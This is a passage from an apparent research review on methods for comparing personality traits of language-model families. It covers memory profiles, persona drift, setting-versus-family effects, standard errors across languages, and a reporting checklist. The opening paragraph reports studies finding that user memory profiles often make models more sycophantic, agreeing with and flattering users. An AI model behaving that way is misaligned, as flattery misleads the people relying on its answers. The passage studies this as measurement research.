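Some chatbot apps keep a memory profile, a summary of what the user has told the chatbot. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that these profiles often made models agree with users more. But they had no such effect on Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was poor at building them, and context about the user didn't make GPT-5.1 more flattering. Two models could therefore agree with users equally often in a test without memory but differ once they have information about the user.

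To find out why, researchers need to vary the profile and the conversation separately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) invents users whose profiles either match the question or don't. It also compares earlier conversations that reveal the user's character with purely analytical ones. These comparisons can help determine whether a model is responding to who the user is or to any personal context.

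Conversation length also affects results, and questionnaires can miss the effect. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned characters for 18 turns. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' self-reports rose by at most 0.20 points on average, while observers' ratings of how strongly they expressed the most intense characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the researchers had described the character. A default trait such as warmth might fade at a different rate, and no study seems to have compared model families on this. In comparisons of agents, researchers also need to match the harness settings.

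### Settings compared with families

Few studies measure both kinds of effect on the same scale. Where they do, the setting often matters more:

| Measure | Effect of a setting | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, from 1 to 5 | 0.71 (GPT-4o, English to Chinese) | 0.36 (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in English) |
| Credibility of an ethnonationalist claim, from 0 to 100 | About 70 (Grok 4.1 Fast, API to web) | 40–60 (Grok 4.1 Fast and other companies' models) |
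| Share of variation in self-reports, *Stable Personas* | 92.3% (assigned character) | 0.3% |
| Share of variation in observers' ratings, *Stable Personas* | 89.5% (assigned character) | 2.6% |

GPT-4o's drop in openness is also larger than any Big Five difference that *Effects of personality steering* reports between GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The largest of those differences was 0.68, for extraversion.

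The shares from *Stable Personas* overstate how much settings matter in everyday use, because the characters were designed to range from mild to intense, and a wider range of characters automatically accounts for a larger share of the variation. The first two rows are also striking cases rather than typical ones. Differences between families can also be large. Findeis and colleagues found a gap in bold and italic type between Gemini and the two later GPT versions that was more than half the length of the scale, so a setting would need a very large effect to reverse it. But those scores come from English prompts and the API.

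### Averaging over many settings

Someone who believes in family-level differences can reply that settings only add noise, and that one family may still be warmer on average. That is a reasonable position, and researchers can test it. For each setting, they calculate the difference between two models, D = A − B. Anything that affects both models equally cancels out. If the n settings are a fair sample of those people use, the average difference has a standard error of

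SE = SD(D) / √n

For openness, GPT-4o minus DeepSeek-V3 is 0.36 in English and −0.78 in Chinese. The average of −0.21 slightly favors DeepSeek-V3, but its standard error is 0.57 (the standard deviation of the two differences, 0.81, divided by √2), so two languages are too few to establish which model is more open overall. If other languages varied as much, researchers would need about 60 languages for a gap of 0.21 to be twice its standard error. Repeating the English and Chinese tests 3,000 times instead of 30, or adding 100 rewordings in English, wouldn't help, because the sample size here is the number of languages.

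Researchers therefore have to sample every kind of setting they want to generalize over, and test all the models on the same sample. *CAPE* (2025) uses three variants each of temperature, instruction, question wording, option wording and option order. Crossing them all would give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a larger design by Huang and colleagues, with 2,500 combinations that also vary the language. Selecting combinations at random can reduce the number of tests, but it may leave gaps. *Clash of Languages* drew ten of 125 possible prompts for each combination of language and topic, and the prompts covered all five aspects of the topic in only 124 of the 224 combinations. Drawing two prompts per aspect would have avoided this.

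A claim about model families also requires a sample with several versions from each family. An average score across languages depends on how much weight each language gets. A company with users in 20 countries might weight languages by how much they are used, but someone who writes only in Chinese needs only the Chinese scores.

### What a comparison should report

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist that covers how the researchers reached the models and whether each request was separate. For a comparison of model families, others would need to know:

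- the exact version of each model, the test dates, and whether the researchers used an app, the developer's API or another company's service
- every prompt in full, including system prompts and translations
- the temperature and reasoning effort, or a note that the researchers left them at the default
- whether memory was on, which earlier messages the model could see, and how long the conversations were
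- the number of runs, question orders and wordings, and what happened to refusals and invalid answers
- the judge model's version and instructions, or how the researchers recruited human raters
- each model's score and spread in every setting, as well as the average
- the responses themselves, since developers withdraw models
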